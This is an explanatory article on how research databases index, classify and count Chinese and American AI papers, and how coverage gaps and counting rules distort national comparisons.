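# How research databases count Chinese AI papers, and how far this distorts national comparisons

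## How a paper becomes part of a national count

Comparisons of national research output usually rest on bibliographic databases, which are large catalogues of scholarly papers. They record each paper's title, authors and place of publication and, where available, the institutions its authors list and the works it cites. To compare Chinese and American research in artificial intelligence (AI), an analyst searches one of these databases for AI papers and counts them by country. Governments, think tanks and journalists use the totals to say which country is ahead.

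A country's total depends on the database, because no database holds every paper. Databases differ most in their coverage of conference papers, articles in Chinese-language journals, and preprints, which are papers posted publicly before or without formal peer review.

A hypothetical paper on training language models has six authors: four at American universities, one at a Chinese university and one at a French laboratory. They post it on arXiv, the field's main preprint server, in October 2024. They present it at a conference in July 2025, and a publisher includes it in the proceedings. Five steps then determine how the paper affects each country's share. A database must index it, meaning store a record of it. A rule must label it as AI. Its authors' affiliations, the institutions they name on the paper, must identify their countries. A counting rule assigns credit among those countries,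 and an analyst divides each country's total by a denominator to get its share.

### Getting into a database

The Web of Science grew out of the Science Citation Index of 1964 and now belongs to the analytics company Clarivate. Most studies use its selective part, the Web of Science Core Collection. According to Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection*, this has more than 22,000 journals and 101 million records in six editions: three long-standing journal indexes (for science, social science, and arts and humanities), a newer Emerging Sources Citation Index, a Book Citation Index and the Conference Proceedings Citation Index. McMaster University Library's *Web of Science* guide explains that subscribers can search the editions separately or together. Many studies leave out the proceedings, so they do not count the six-author paper.

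Clarivate's own editors choose the journals, using the 24 quality tests and four citation impact tests in its *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria*. A journal that passes the quality tests enters the Emerging Sources index, and one that also passes the impact tests can move up to one of the three older indexes. At present Clarivate judges new submissions on quality alone and puts every successful one in Emerging Sources, so a study that searches only the Science Citation Index Expanded will miss most of the journals added recently. Articles may be in any language, so a Chinese-language journal can qualify if its publisher provides titles and abstracts in English and names, affiliations and references in Roman script.

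Clarivate has a separate set of 26 criteria for conference proceedings. Under its *Conference proceedings citation index evaluation process and selection criteria*, only publishers may submit a volume, and only after Clarivate has accepted them as partners. The editors judge each volume on its own, so they may accept a conference's proceedings one year and not the next. They give priority to conferences from the current and previous year. None of the six editions includes preprints. Clarivate put those in a separate Preprint Citation Index, whose launch was reported by Upstream, a blog on scholarly communication.

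Scopus, which the publisher Elsevier launched in 2004, is also selective but has long focused more on conferences. An outside board of researchers and librarians reviews the journals. Elsevier's *Content policy and selection* requires peer review, regular publication, a statement on publication ethics, and titles and abstracts in English. The Scopus *Content Coverage Guide* lists more than 11.7 million conference papers as of March 2023, over 12% of the database. Elsevier concentrates on fields that publish much of their research at conferences, such as computer science, and excludes conferences that publish only abstracts. Scopus also stores preprints from 2017 onward from selected servers, but leaves them out of its document and citation counts. The six-author paper would not add to an ordinary Scopus count until Scopus added its proceedings volume.

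Dimensions, from the London company Digital Science, describes its approach as inclusive. It takes in whatever its data sources cover, so long as the item is of a supported type, instead of having a panel of editors choose journals. According to its *Publications* help page, it indexes roughly 160 million articles, books and chapters, including preprints but not reports or working papers. A publication still needs an identifier from one of a few registries or repositories, which Dimensions lists as Crossref (the main registration agency for the DOI codes that identify papers), the biomedical archives PubMed and PubMed Central, arXiv, and the Japanese platform J-STAGE. The list has no Chinese registry, so a Chinese journal that registers its articles only with a Chinese registry is not included, whatever its quality.

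OpenAlex is the free alternative, and many recent studies use it. It succeeded Microsoft Academic Graph, a free catalogue of scholarly literature that Microsoft Research ran until the company closed the project. Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022), in *OpenAlex*, describe the new database as a drop-in replacement. Their nonprofit, OurResearch, since renamed OpenAlex, launched it on 1 January 2022, the day Microsoft retired its catalogue. OpenAlex kept the Microsoft records and adds to them from Crossref, PubMed, arXiv, thousands of institutional repositories and publishers' web pages (OpenAlex, *How it's built*). It applies no test of quality comparable to Clarivate's.

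OpenAlex has grown considerably. Priem and his co-authors reported about 209 million works in 2022. By November 2025, according to the guide *OpenAlex* (2025), there were 271.3 million, and users could include another 192 million records with poorer metadata. OpenAlex's *Works Overview* now shows about 329 million. Some of the added works are new research, and others are older works that OpenAlex had not collected before, so an analyst who downloads the data twice, a year apart, may get different counts for the same decade.

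The six-author paper would enter Dimensions or OpenAlex through arXiv, months before the conference. arXiv dates from 1991, became an independent nonprofit in July 2026 and holds more than three million papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and a few neighbouring fields. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and of scholarly value, but nobody peer-reviews it. However, The Decoder reported that review articles and position papers in computer science now need proof of acceptance elsewhere. Since February 2026 arXiv has also required an English version of every paper, as Feder described in *Physics Today*. This changed little, since only about 1% of submissions were in other languages, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *Nature*.

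The largest database of research in Chinese is CNKI, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure. Tongfang Knowledge Network, a company that Tsinghua University founded, developed CNKI and is its sole owner, according to East View's *China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) Frequently Asked Questions*. East View distributes CNKI abroad, and its *China Academic Journals* reports more than 8,400 academic journals in the collection, nearly 2,000 of them in the higher "core" tier. CNKI also holds theses and conference proceedings. Wanfang Data, a company that grew out of the Chinese science ministry's information institute, sells a rival collection of similar kinds of material. Both databases hold mainly Chinese publications, so neither can supply the American figures for a comparison.

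China's market regulator found that CNKI had signed exclusive agreements forbidding journals and universities to license their papers to anyone else, the Global Times' *Chinese online academic database CNKI hit with heavy fine after antitrust probe* reported. The practice dated from 2014. After the regulator fined it in 2022, CNKI promised to end its exclusive agreements with universities, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's antitrust body fines academic database platform owner CNKI*. It is less clear how far the agreements kept bibliographic records, as opposed to full texts, out of foreign databases.

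Some analysts combine sources, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, does in its Merged Academic Corpus. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes statistics from the corpus. ETO's documentation, *Merged Academic Corpus*, describes more than 280 million articles from OpenAlex, arXiv, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and The Lens. CSET removes duplicates by matching titles, abstracts, reference lists, DOIs, years and authors' surnames. Where two versions of a paper carry different years, it keeps the earlier one. The six-author paper would therefore count for 2024 in this corpus and for 2025 in an index that holds only the proceedings. ETO warns that many Chinese publications are missing from the corpus because they appear only in journals that none of the five sources cover.

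### From a record to a share

A paper in a database must still be identified as AI. The field has no agreed boundary, and an analyst can search for keywords, use the database's subject categories, or use a classifier, a program that sorts papers by their text. OpenAlex runs classifiers on titles and abstracts. For the Merged Academic Corpus, CSET trained language models on arXiv papers, whose authors choose subject tags that arXiv's editors can revise. It then applied the models to all other papers from 2010 onward with an English title or abstract. Papers that the models tag as computer vision, language processing or robotics also count as AI. A paper with neither an English title nor an English abstract gets no tag, so it can be in the corpus but missing from the AI total.

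Databases assign papers to countries by author affiliation, regardless of the author's nationality, place of training or source of funds. Papers that a Chinese citizen writes at Stanford add to the American count, and those written after a move to Beijing add to the Chinese count. Both OpenAlex and CSET try to match the address printed on the paper to an entry in ROR, a public registry of research organisations and their locations. CSET uses its own model for organisations without an entry, but 28% of the distinct organisations in its corpus still have no country. Some records list no affiliation, and Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, found that this gap was widening. The analyst also has to decide whether to include Hong Kong papers in China's total, since many databases give Hong Kong its own country code.

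The six-author paper is now linked to three countries. Under full counting, every country with an author on a paper gets credit for one whole paper. Under fractional counting, the countries share credit for one paper, usually in proportion to how many authors each has, though some analysts split it equally.

| Counting rule | United States | China | France | Total credit | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
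| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Fractional, by author | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fractional, equal parts | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.00 |

The effect on a national comparison depends on how many such papers there are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a database holds 100 AI papers: 40 with only American authors, 40 with only Chinese authors, and 20 with the same mix of authors as the example. Full counting gives the United States and China 60 papers each. Fractional counting by author gives the United States 53.3 and China 43.3, so the United States leads by almost a quarter. Both results are valid, because full counting measures how many papers people in a country helped to write, and fractional counting is closer to how much of the writing they did. Comparing a full count from one publication with a fractional count from another is misleading.

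The choice of denominator causes similar confusion. In the same invented database, China's 60 papers under full counting are 60% of the 100 papers but 43% of the 140 credits, because each joint paper counts three times. As a share of papers, the United States also has 60% and France has 20%, so the percentages add up to 140. If the database also held 25 papers with no recorded affiliation, China's share of all papers would drop to 48%, while its known-country share, which leaves those 25 out, would stay at 60%. The ratio of China's count to that of the United States is 1 in every case, so it is often safer to quote, although it is also distorted if one country's papers lack affiliations more often than the other's.

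### When a gap in coverage matters

Every database is incomplete, and it does not follow that every comparison is biased. Let N be the number of AI papers a country really produces, and let c be coverage, the share of those papers that the database contains. If nothing else goes wrong, the analyst observes c × N papers for each country. Dividing China's figure by the American one gives

observed ratio = (c_China / c_US) × (N_China / N_US)

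The last term is the true ratio, which the analyst wants to know. The term before it is relative coverage, one country's coverage divided by the other's. When relative coverage is 1, the observed ratio equals the true ratio, however many papers the database leaves out. The table below uses invented numbers. China actually produces 1,200 papers and the United States 1,000, so the true ratio is 1.2.

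| Coverage, China | Coverage, US | Relative coverage | Chinese papers found | US papers found | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 600 | 500 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 480 | 800 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1,080 | 600 | 1.8 |

A more complete database does not always give a more accurate national comparison. The database that misses half of each country's papers still gives the correct ratio between the countries. The one with 90% of Chinese papers and 60% of American ones is by far the most complete of the three, but it makes a modest Chinese lead look large.

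The formula also shows how much bias it would take to overturn a finding. If a database puts China ahead by a ratio of 1.8, the United States can really be ahead only if the database covers Chinese papers more than 1.8 times as well as American ones. If the ratio is 1.05, a coverage difference of just over 5% is enough, and any of these databases could easily have one that large. For a country's share of the world total, the bias depends on how coverage of its papers compares with the average coverage of all countries' papers.

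A database can cover countries unequally even when it applies the same rules to all of them. Suppose it holds 90% of all journal articles and 30% of all conference papers, wherever they come from. If 80% of Chinese AI papers appear in journals and 20% at conferences, while American papers divide evenly, coverage is 78% for China (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%) and 60% for the United States. Relative coverage is then 1.3, a 30% advantage for China that comes only from a rule about types of publication. A rule about language can have the opposite effect. Real databases apply both kinds of rule, so the direction of the overall bias is hard to guess without measuring it.

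Losses after indexing affect the ratio in the same way. If a classifier recognises 90% of American AI papers but 60% of Chinese ones, the observed ratio of Chinese to American papers falls by a further third.

N is hard to determine because nobody has a complete list of the world's AI papers. Researchers can take an independent list, such as one university's publications or one conference's programme, and check how much of it a database holds. They can also repeat a comparison in a second database with different rules. If the result barely changes, that is somewhat reassuring, but only weakly so if both databases leave out the same material.

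A constant error in relative coverage makes the observed ratio wrong but doesn't affect its growth rate. It does shift the date at which one country appears to overtake the other. If relative coverage stays at 0.5, China draws level in the database only when it produces twice as many papers as the other country. If the true ratio were rising by 10% a year, the crossover would appear about seven years late.

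If relative coverage changes, the growth rate is wrong too. In this invented case, both countries produce 1,000 papers every year while the database owner gradually adds Chinese journals.

| Year | Coverage, China | Coverage, US | Chinese papers found | US papers found | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40% | 80% | 400 | 800 | 0.50 |
| 2020 | 60% | 80% | 600 | 800 | 0.75 |
| 2022 | 80% | 80% | 800 | 800 | 1.00 |

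A chart of the last column would show China catching up with the United States in four years, even though only the database had changed.

Something similar has happened, though for research in all fields together. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, used full counting on papers from 2000 to 2023 that OpenAlex labels as English. China's output appeared to rise sharply until it matched the American total in 2011, then fall steeply until 2016. The Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth over the same years. The rise and fall disappeared when the researchers removed the papers that OpenAlex had taken from CNKI, which was supplying almost none by 2016.

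Smaller shifts of this kind are harder to spot. ETO cautions that the latest years in its corpus are incomplete because sources take time to deliver their records. Counts for those years can therefore dip even if publishing has not fallen, and the ratio will also shift if Chinese records arrive more slowly than American ones. The selective databases also change which journals they cover. When Scopus drops a journal, the articles it has already indexed normally stay but no new ones are added, so in the data it looks as if a group of authors stopped publishing. In the 2026 edition of Clarivate's journal rankings, the number of journals published in China and India grew fastest, according to KTU Library's *Clarivate Analytics Journal Metrics for 2025 and a Webinar* (2026). That may mean that there is more Chinese research or that Clarivate now counts more of the existing research, and the number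 of journals alone is not enough to tell which.

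## Four readings of China's lead in AI papers

Almost everyone who counts recent AI papers finds more from China than from the United States, but analysts disagree about how much this finding matters. Some accept it as it stands. Bibliometricians, who study research through its publication records, argue that the databases still miss a large part of China's output. Others object that the totals count every paper equally. A fourth group doubts that papers are a good measure of national strength in a field where companies do much of the leading work.

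### China leads, and the counts are good enough to show it

Daniel Hook made this case in *DeepSeek and the New Geopolitics of AI* (July 2025). Hook is chief executive of Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions, and he used that database to track AI papers, collaborations and citations from 2000 to 2024. Ellis (2025) summarized the main figures for the company in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. World output of AI papers grew from just under 10,000 in 2000 to 60,000 in 2024. In 2024 China published as many AI papers as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, and received more than 40% of the world's citation attention. That year, 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers.

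Hook also put the number of active AI researchers at 30,000 in China, 20,000 in the EU and 10,000 in the United States, according to Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off*. He concluded from all this that "the direction of travel appears inexorable". The headline of Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) slightly overstates the claim, since the article itself says "matched" rather than "more".

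Other databases show the same order. In Scopus data published by Times Higher Education, China had just over 41,000 AI papers from 2011 to 2015 and the United States had almost 25,500. According to a report by Fudan University, Nature Research Intelligence and a Shanghai institute, covered in Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*, China took first place in 2018 and had passed the EU and the United States combined by 2022. Hung (2025) used OpenAlex with fractional counting and found that the combined American and EU share fell from over 57% in 2000 to under 25% in 2025. *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, by the commentator Dror Poleg, also uses OpenAlex and puts China's share of AI articles in 2025 at roughly twice the American share.

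Uneven coverage can't easily explain a two-to-one lead. The United States would really be ahead only if OpenAlex covered Chinese AI articles more than twice as completely as American ones, and the gaps that researchers have documented in its Chinese records would instead lower China's count.

The size of China's lead is much less certain than its existence, because the definition of AI can change it greatly even within one database. Draux, in *Research on artificial intelligence*, also used Dimensions and works for Digital Science, but counted applied fields such as bioinformatics and computational chemistry as well as artificial intelligence and machine learning. On that definition, China alone published nearly 60,000 papers in 2023, about as many as Hook found for the whole world a year later. Hook's definition must be far narrower, but Ellis gives neither the definition nor the rule for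 crediting joint papers. Draux's totals for the decade or so to 2023 put the United States first, with 772,000 papers to China's 465,000, although China led in the final year. Those totals seem inconsistent with the yearly figures in the same article. Even spread over twelve years, 772,000 papers would average about 64,000 a year, more than the nearly 60,000 that put China first in 2023.

### Western databases hide much of what China publishes

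CSET's analysts included CNKI in their merged corpus alongside five mainly English-language sources, then compared AI counts with and without it. They reasoned that the language and place of publication can change an assessment of who leads. The corpus has since lost most of the CNKI material. ETO says Chinese policies have made Chinese-language data hard to obtain. Its Research Almanac now covers only papers with an English title or abstract, and ETO advises readers to be especially careful with the Almanac's figures for China.

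People who see these numbers second-hand could easily miss a change in which papers are counted. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) described the CSET series as English- and Chinese-language publications. The 2026 version of the same chart covers only papers with an English title or abstract.

Bibliometricians have documented the gap for research in general. *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* (Shu, Julien and Larivière, 2018) cites official Chinese figures according to which the Web of Science leaves out more than 97% of Chinese-language journals. The study compares the Web of Science with VIP, a Chinese database of about 14,000 journals. For 2008 to 2015, the Web of Science had 1.45 million papers with a Chinese address and VIP had almost 30 million. This difference overstates the loss of serious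 research, because VIP includes academic journals of every standard and the Web of Science is selective.

Shu and his co-authors also listed the hundred or so most productive Chinese authors in each database for each of 115 disciplines. On average, only 11% of the names appeared on both lists. China's elite universities employed 65% of the top authors in the Web of Science but 40% of those in VIP, while other universities employed 16% and 33%. The researchers partly attribute the difference to promotion rules, since most elite universities require international papers and the rest accept domestic ones. An analyst who uses only the Web of Science therefore sees mostly China's best-funded institutions.

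OpenAlex lacks most of the articles in China's core Chinese-language journals, although it was supposed to be more inclusive. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested it against 1,987 Chinese-language journals from Peking University Library's list of core titles, which carry weight in Chinese research evaluation. The team came from Wuhan, Leiden and Wanfang, and Wanfang supplied the benchmark. OpenAlex had 37% of the journals and only 24% of those journals' articles. If the missing journals are about the same size as the others, it holds roughly 9% of what the core journals have published. More than 94% of the articles it holds were already in Microsoft's old catalogue, so OpenAlex has added very little since.

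Zheng and colleagues traced the disappearance of CNKI papers from OpenAlex. They suspect that CNKI's restrictions on overseas users caused it, though their evidence is circumstantial, and they warn that the loss could lead policymakers to undervalue China's contribution.

None of these studies is about AI in particular. Shu and colleagues think the Web of Science is good enough for fields in which Chinese researchers have nearly stopped publishing at home, such as condensed matter physics, where it included 96% of their papers. Across the technology disciplines they studied, the average was 7%. Computer science belongs to that broad area, but much of AI is as international as physics. The databases could therefore be missing very few Chinese AI papers, if the field resembles condensed matter physics, or most of them, if it resembles engineering as a whole.

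### Totals flatter China

A national total gives a routine application of a known method the same weight as the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts that China publishes the most AI papers. But ITIF (2024) found that they had less impact than American ones, with fewer citations and less private-sector involvement. The contrast is sharpest in the Scopus figures for 2011 to 2015, which rank China first in volume and 34th in field-weighted citation impact, a measure that adjusts a paper's citations for its subject and year.

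Publishing incentives also give us reason to expect some padding. Chinese universities have used counts of Web of Science papers in promotion decisions since the 1980s, as Shu and his co-authors describe, and some have paid their staff for publishing abroad. People paid per paper will probably write more papers, whether or not they have more to report.

CSET took the argument furthest by comparing high-impact work from 2010 to 2019. At 13 top AI conferences, China's share of papers rose from 13% to 31%, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. These conferences are selective and computer scientists treat them as major outlets, so acceptance is a sign of quality that is available before citations accumulate. The United States was still well ahead by this measure in 2019, but among the most-cited 5% of AI papers, China went from half the American number in 2010 to parity in 2019.

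In *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (2019), Cady and Etzioni forecast that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 10% of papers in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025. CSET's later *Studying tech competition through research output* finds that China passed the United States in the top 10% in 2016, four years earlier than forecast. The two teams used different collections of papers and different definitions of AI, which is probably enough to explain the gap. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, which uses OpenAlex data ending in 2022, also puts China ahead in the top 10%.

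CSET's figures on joint papers allow an estimate of the size of China's lead. In 2021, papers with authors in both countries made up 28% of America's highly cited AI papers and about 17% of China's. Since these are the same papers, China's total must have been about 28/17, or 1.65, times America's. Without the joint papers, the ratio rises to about 1.9.

So the United States no longer leads among the top 10% of AI papers by citations. Arguing that it leads on quality requires a narrower measure, such as papers at the leading conferences, the top 1% by citations, or particular subfields. CSET found some support for that argument in two subfields. From 2018 to 2022, American researchers produced more of the highly cited papers in machine learning and natural language processing, even though China produced more in AI as a whole.

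### Paper counts say little about national strength in AI

A country could slip in the counts as it got stronger in AI if its companies became more secretive. When a company finds a much cheaper way to train a model, its country gains a paper only if the researchers publish the method, even though keeping it secret may be worth more to the country. No database can correct this, because research that nobody writes up leaves no paper to count.

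Some of the clearest statements of this view come from people who produce the counts. CSET's analysts treat published research as one input to innovation, and a particularly poor guide in areas dominated by companies or armed forces, which publish less. So they also look at patents, investment and companies' market shares. According to the documentation for ETO's Research Almanac, the researchers behind it, Zach Arnold, Jennifer Melot and Dewey Murdick, have no way of knowing how much "hidden" research there is, or how including it would change their figures. They advise against using the Almanac on its own to decide which country is ahead.

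BlueDot Impact's *State of AI in different countries* compares leading laboratories and notable models instead. It draws on Stanford University's 2023 AI Index, which lists 16 significant machine-learning systems from the United States, 8 from the United Kingdom and 3 from China. These figures cover the systems people argue about, but they are old, and deciding which systems are significant still takes judgment.

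The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which tracks highly cited papers in 64 technologies, defends the use of research counts. Its analysts write in *Could've seen it coming*, published in The Strategist, that high-impact research is a leading indicator of innovation, though not the full picture. They point out that their tracker showed China's rise in machine learning before the wider world noticed. Hook similarly treats the DeepSeek chatbot, released in January 2025, as a symbol of China's rise. One correct prediction is weak evidence that an indicator is reliable. A stronger test would measure how often, across all 64 technologies, a lead in papers was followed by a lead in products.

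A better reply is that companies do publish. Draux found that they overtook nonprofit organisations as publishers of AI research in 2018 and governments in 2021. CSET's analysts noted that most of the works on OpenAI's publications page were arXiv preprints, and that one of these, on deep double descent, was among the most-cited AI papers of 2019. But companies could be publishing more papers while publishing a smaller share of their research, and only they know that share.

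Citation studies have the same limit. HKU's *Visibility Is Not Disruption* analyzes 399,881 academic and industry papers, measuring separately how often others cite a paper and how far it redirects later work. This is a finer measure than a citation count, but the industry papers still include only what companies chose to release.

### How far they can all be right

Many of these claims are about different things. The table gives some of the results as ratios, where above 1 means China is ahead. Each ratio is one published share or total divided by another, except for Poleg's, which is his own summary, and the last, which is the estimate from joint papers.

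| Analysis | Data | Papers counted | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education | Scopus, 2011–2015 | All AI papers | 1.6 |
| Draux | Dimensions, decade or so to 2023 | All AI papers, wide definition | 0.6 |
| Poleg | OpenAlex, 2025 | AI articles | about 2 |
| CSET | 13 top conferences, 2019 | Conference papers | 0.6 |
| CSET | CSET's corpus, 2019 | Most-cited 5% | 1.0 |
| CSET | CSET's corpus, 2021 | Most-cited 10% | about 1.65 |

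If the bibliometricians are right about the missing journals, Hook's conclusion about volume gets stronger, since nearly all the papers his data leaves out are Chinese. Hook also accepts part of the case against paper counts. He thinks the United States still leads in turning AI research into innovation, because its universities and companies work closely together.

China can also lead in total papers while trailing in some of the work that matters most for frontier models. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China AI Research by Topic*, finds that China leads in most of the large applied topics, while the United States is stronger in selected frontier areas. CSET found a similar division in the top papers of the 2010s. Chinese papers clustered in computer vision and in applications to surveillance and industry, while American papers clustered in transformers, deep reinforcement learning, and AI ethics and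 safety.

### Where they part

The main disagreements start with which papers are missing and whose they are. The bibliometricians point to articles in domestic Chinese journals, often from universities outside the elite. Those who stress company research point to work that leading laboratories do not publish. Much of this is presumably American, though nobody has measured it. Leaving out the domestic journals makes China look weaker than it is, and leaving out unpublished research may do the same to the United States. Better coverage of Chinese journals would close only the first gap, so it could move a count of papers further from the actual balance of research.

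It is also unclear whether coverage matters more than labels and metadata. CSET compared its results for machine learning and natural language processing with ASPI's, which use the Web of Science. ASPI put China ahead in highly cited machine-learning papers and about level with the United States in language processing, whereas CSET put the United States ahead in both. But the two analyses differed in four respects, and the comparison cannot show which of them mattered: the database, the method of finding relevant papers, the rule for joint papers and the set of papers used to define "highly cited". Hook and Draux both used Dimensions, so the contrast between them is easier to interpret. It suggests that the definition of AI alone can change a count several times over. Missing metadata can also lower a country's count even when a database covers its papers well. Zhang and colleagues found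 that the Chinese articles in OpenAlex often lack their authors' affiliations, which can keep them out of China's total.

Missing papers can affect counts of highly cited papers even if nobody cites them, because the top group is a share of whatever the database holds. If a database has 1,000 AI papers, its top tenth is 100. Adding 500 Chinese-language papers that no other paper in the database cites expands the top tenth to 150, and all 50 new places go to papers that were already in the database but had previously been outside the top tenth. Each country's number of highly cited papers can therefore change without any new citations.

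Last, correcting the counts might not change every decision, because some advice would stay the same after almost any correction. Digital Science's *Securing R&D Intelligence in the Age of Geopolitical AI* (2026) starts from Hook's finding, argues that US agencies need to watch their researchers' ties to China more closely, and offers them Dimensions to do so. The company gains from that conclusion, but the advice would be much the same if China's lead were half as large.

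The choice of measure matters more for immigration policy. Hook writes that "the US is overwhelmingly losing talent to China". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found 87 still at American institutions and ten at Chinese companies or universities. Hook may still be right about ordinary researchers, who are much more numerous. A government that wants to keep leading researchers would learn more from tracking them individually, as Carnegie did, than from any count of papers.

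## Conference papers, preprints and research that companies do not publish

In most sciences, a conference talk is a step towards a journal article. Computer scientists, including AI researchers, more often treat the conference paper as the finished product. They submit a full paper by a fixed deadline, reviewers decide within a few months, and the accepted papers appear together as the conference's proceedings. Speed is a large part of the appeal. *Systematic Analysis of Coverage and Usage of Conference Proceedings* (Michels and Fu, 2013) cites a survey in which computer-vision researchers named the shorter wait between submission and publication as an advantage.

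The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). CVPR is the main conference for computer vision and ACL for language processing, while AAAI covers AI as a whole. Some have grown very fast. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) lists 412 papers at NeurIPS in 2014 and 4,036 in 2024, while ICLR grew from 69 to 2,261.

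Even a few months is a long wait in AI, so many authors post their papers on arXiv before the conference decides whether to accept them. Company laboratories often release their papers only on arXiv, and they leave some of their research unpublished.

### How much a journal count leaves out

Some analysts count only journal articles, as in the search that Liu, Shapira and Yue designed for AI papers in the Web of Science. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives an idea of what such a count misses. Its analysts ran an automatic classifier over English-language computer science publications in OpenAlex and found about 257,900 AI publications for 2024.

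| Where the work appeared | AI publications, 2024 | Share of the published total |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | 124,000 | 48% |
| Repositories such as arXiv | 62,500 | 24% |
| Conferences | 62,000 | 24% |
| Books | 13,000 | 5% |
| Dissertations and other | 2,300 | 1% |

These figures come from the report's chart and add up to about 2% more than the published total. The report's text puts journals at 62.8% and conferences at 23.8%. If the chart is right, those percentages can't both be correct, because they leave 13.4% for everything else, and repositories alone account for 24% in the chart. Excluding repositories from the total would bring journals to about 62%, but it would also bring conferences to 31%. The chart is the better source, and it implies that a journal-only count leaves out roughly half of the field.

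The share of papers published at conferences has fallen from 36.6% in 2013, so a journal-only count would seem to miss a smaller share of papers than it used to. Part of the decline may be temporary. Stanford HAI warns that papers often appear in a repository before OpenAlex records where they were formally published, so some of the 62,500 repository papers will presumably turn out to be conference papers.

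A narrower definition of the field makes the loss larger. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) starts from the AI conferences that the China Computer Federation (CCF) recommends, adds ICLR, and matches 41 conferences and 139 journals in Microsoft Academic Graph. Removing workshop papers and incomplete records left 496,577 papers from 1990 to 2021, half of them from conferences. Journal papers again grew faster than conference papers, 18-fold against 8-fold.

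### Gaps in the indexed proceedings

Adding the Conference Proceedings Citation Index to a search recovers only some of the missing papers, because Clarivate selects proceedings volume by volume and only from partner publishers. Michels and Fu checked how complete the index was by looking up the conferences that Microsoft's academic search engine listed as leading. They compared the number of papers in the search engine with the number in a copy of the Web of Science licensed to German bibliometricians.

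| Conference | Papers, Microsoft | Papers, Web of Science | Web of Science ÷ Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 7,731 | 3,107 | 40% |
| NeurIPS (then called NIPS) | 4,276 | 1,305 | 31% |
| KDD (data mining) | 2,061 | 251 | 12% |
| CHI (human-computer interaction) | 8,341 | 0 | 0% |
| American Control Conference | 12,767 | 13,184 | 103% |

The percentages are rough. The Web of Science listed one networking conference under 31 different spellings, so the researchers may have missed some papers. Even so, an index that held a full set of papers on control engineering but less than a third of NeurIPS papers was a poor base for counting AI research.

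Proceedings also seem to enter the database late. In the same data, which Clarivate's predecessor had last updated in spring 2012, the number of conference papers fell by 29% between 2009 and 2010, while journal articles showed no comparable drop. Michels and Fu could not explain the fall. It may reflect a slow intake of volumes or a change in what the company chose to include. Clarivate now advertises daily updates, but the records it adds each day can still be for older papers.

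According to *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018), Web of Science and Scopus do not normally go back to fill in earlier years after adding a journal or conference, so some gaps are never filled. This practice explained 56% of the documents missing from Web of Science in that study and 49% of those missing from Scopus.

Of the six leading AI conferences, the Web of Science partly covered CVPR and NeurIPS during the 2000s, but how fully it covers them now is unconfirmed. Its coverage of the other four, ICML, ICLR, ACL and AAAI, is unconfirmed for any year. ICLR is the most likely to be missing under the rule about publishers, since it has long put its papers on the reviewing site OpenReview instead of going through a conventional publisher. Scopus probably covers all six better, given Elsevier's stated focus on computer science conferences,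 but this is also unconfirmed for the individual conferences. An analyst can check a database's coverage for a given year by searching for the conference's name and comparing the number of results with the number of papers the organisers accepted.

The overall size of a database cannot replace that check. Purnell (2020), in *Conference proceedings publications in bibliographic databases*, counted conference papers from 1998 to 2018 in Leiden University's copies of the Web of Science, Scopus and Dimensions. The Web of Science had more than Scopus in most years, and about 40% more from 2015 to 2017. Dimensions usually had between 50% and 62% of the Scopus number until 2015, then grew faster. But Purnell cites evidence that the Web of Science and Scopus have few proceedings in common.

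The order can reverse within a particular field. *Citation Counting, Citation Ranking, and h-Index of Human-Computer Interaction Researchers* (2008) found 3,428 citations to these researchers that were only in Scopus and 520 that were only in the Web of Science. Scopus had more mainly because it held more of the field's conference proceedings.

Databases classify conference papers differently. Purnell noticed that Dimensions filed more than 100,000 papers from the Journal of Physics Conference Series as journal articles, while the other two databases treated them as proceedings. The Science Citation Index already contained Lecture Notes in Computer Science, a large proceedings series, before the Web of Science added the proceedings index in 2008. A "journal-only" count can therefore include a fair number of conference papers.

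### Leading conferences and all the others

Leaving out conference papers favours whichever country publishes relatively fewer of them. Excluding the leading AI conferences of the 2010s therefore made China look stronger compared with the United States. At the 13 top conferences that CSET examined, China had 24% as many papers as the United States in 2010 and 61% as many in 2019.

The evidence for proceedings as a whole supports the opposite conclusion. The table uses Michels and Fu's figures for all research fields in the Web of Science in 2009.

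| Publications, 2009 | China's world share | US world share | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 10.2% | 28.2% | 0.36 |
| Conference papers | 26.7% | 15.0% | 1.78 |
| Both together | 13.2% | 25.8% | 0.51 |

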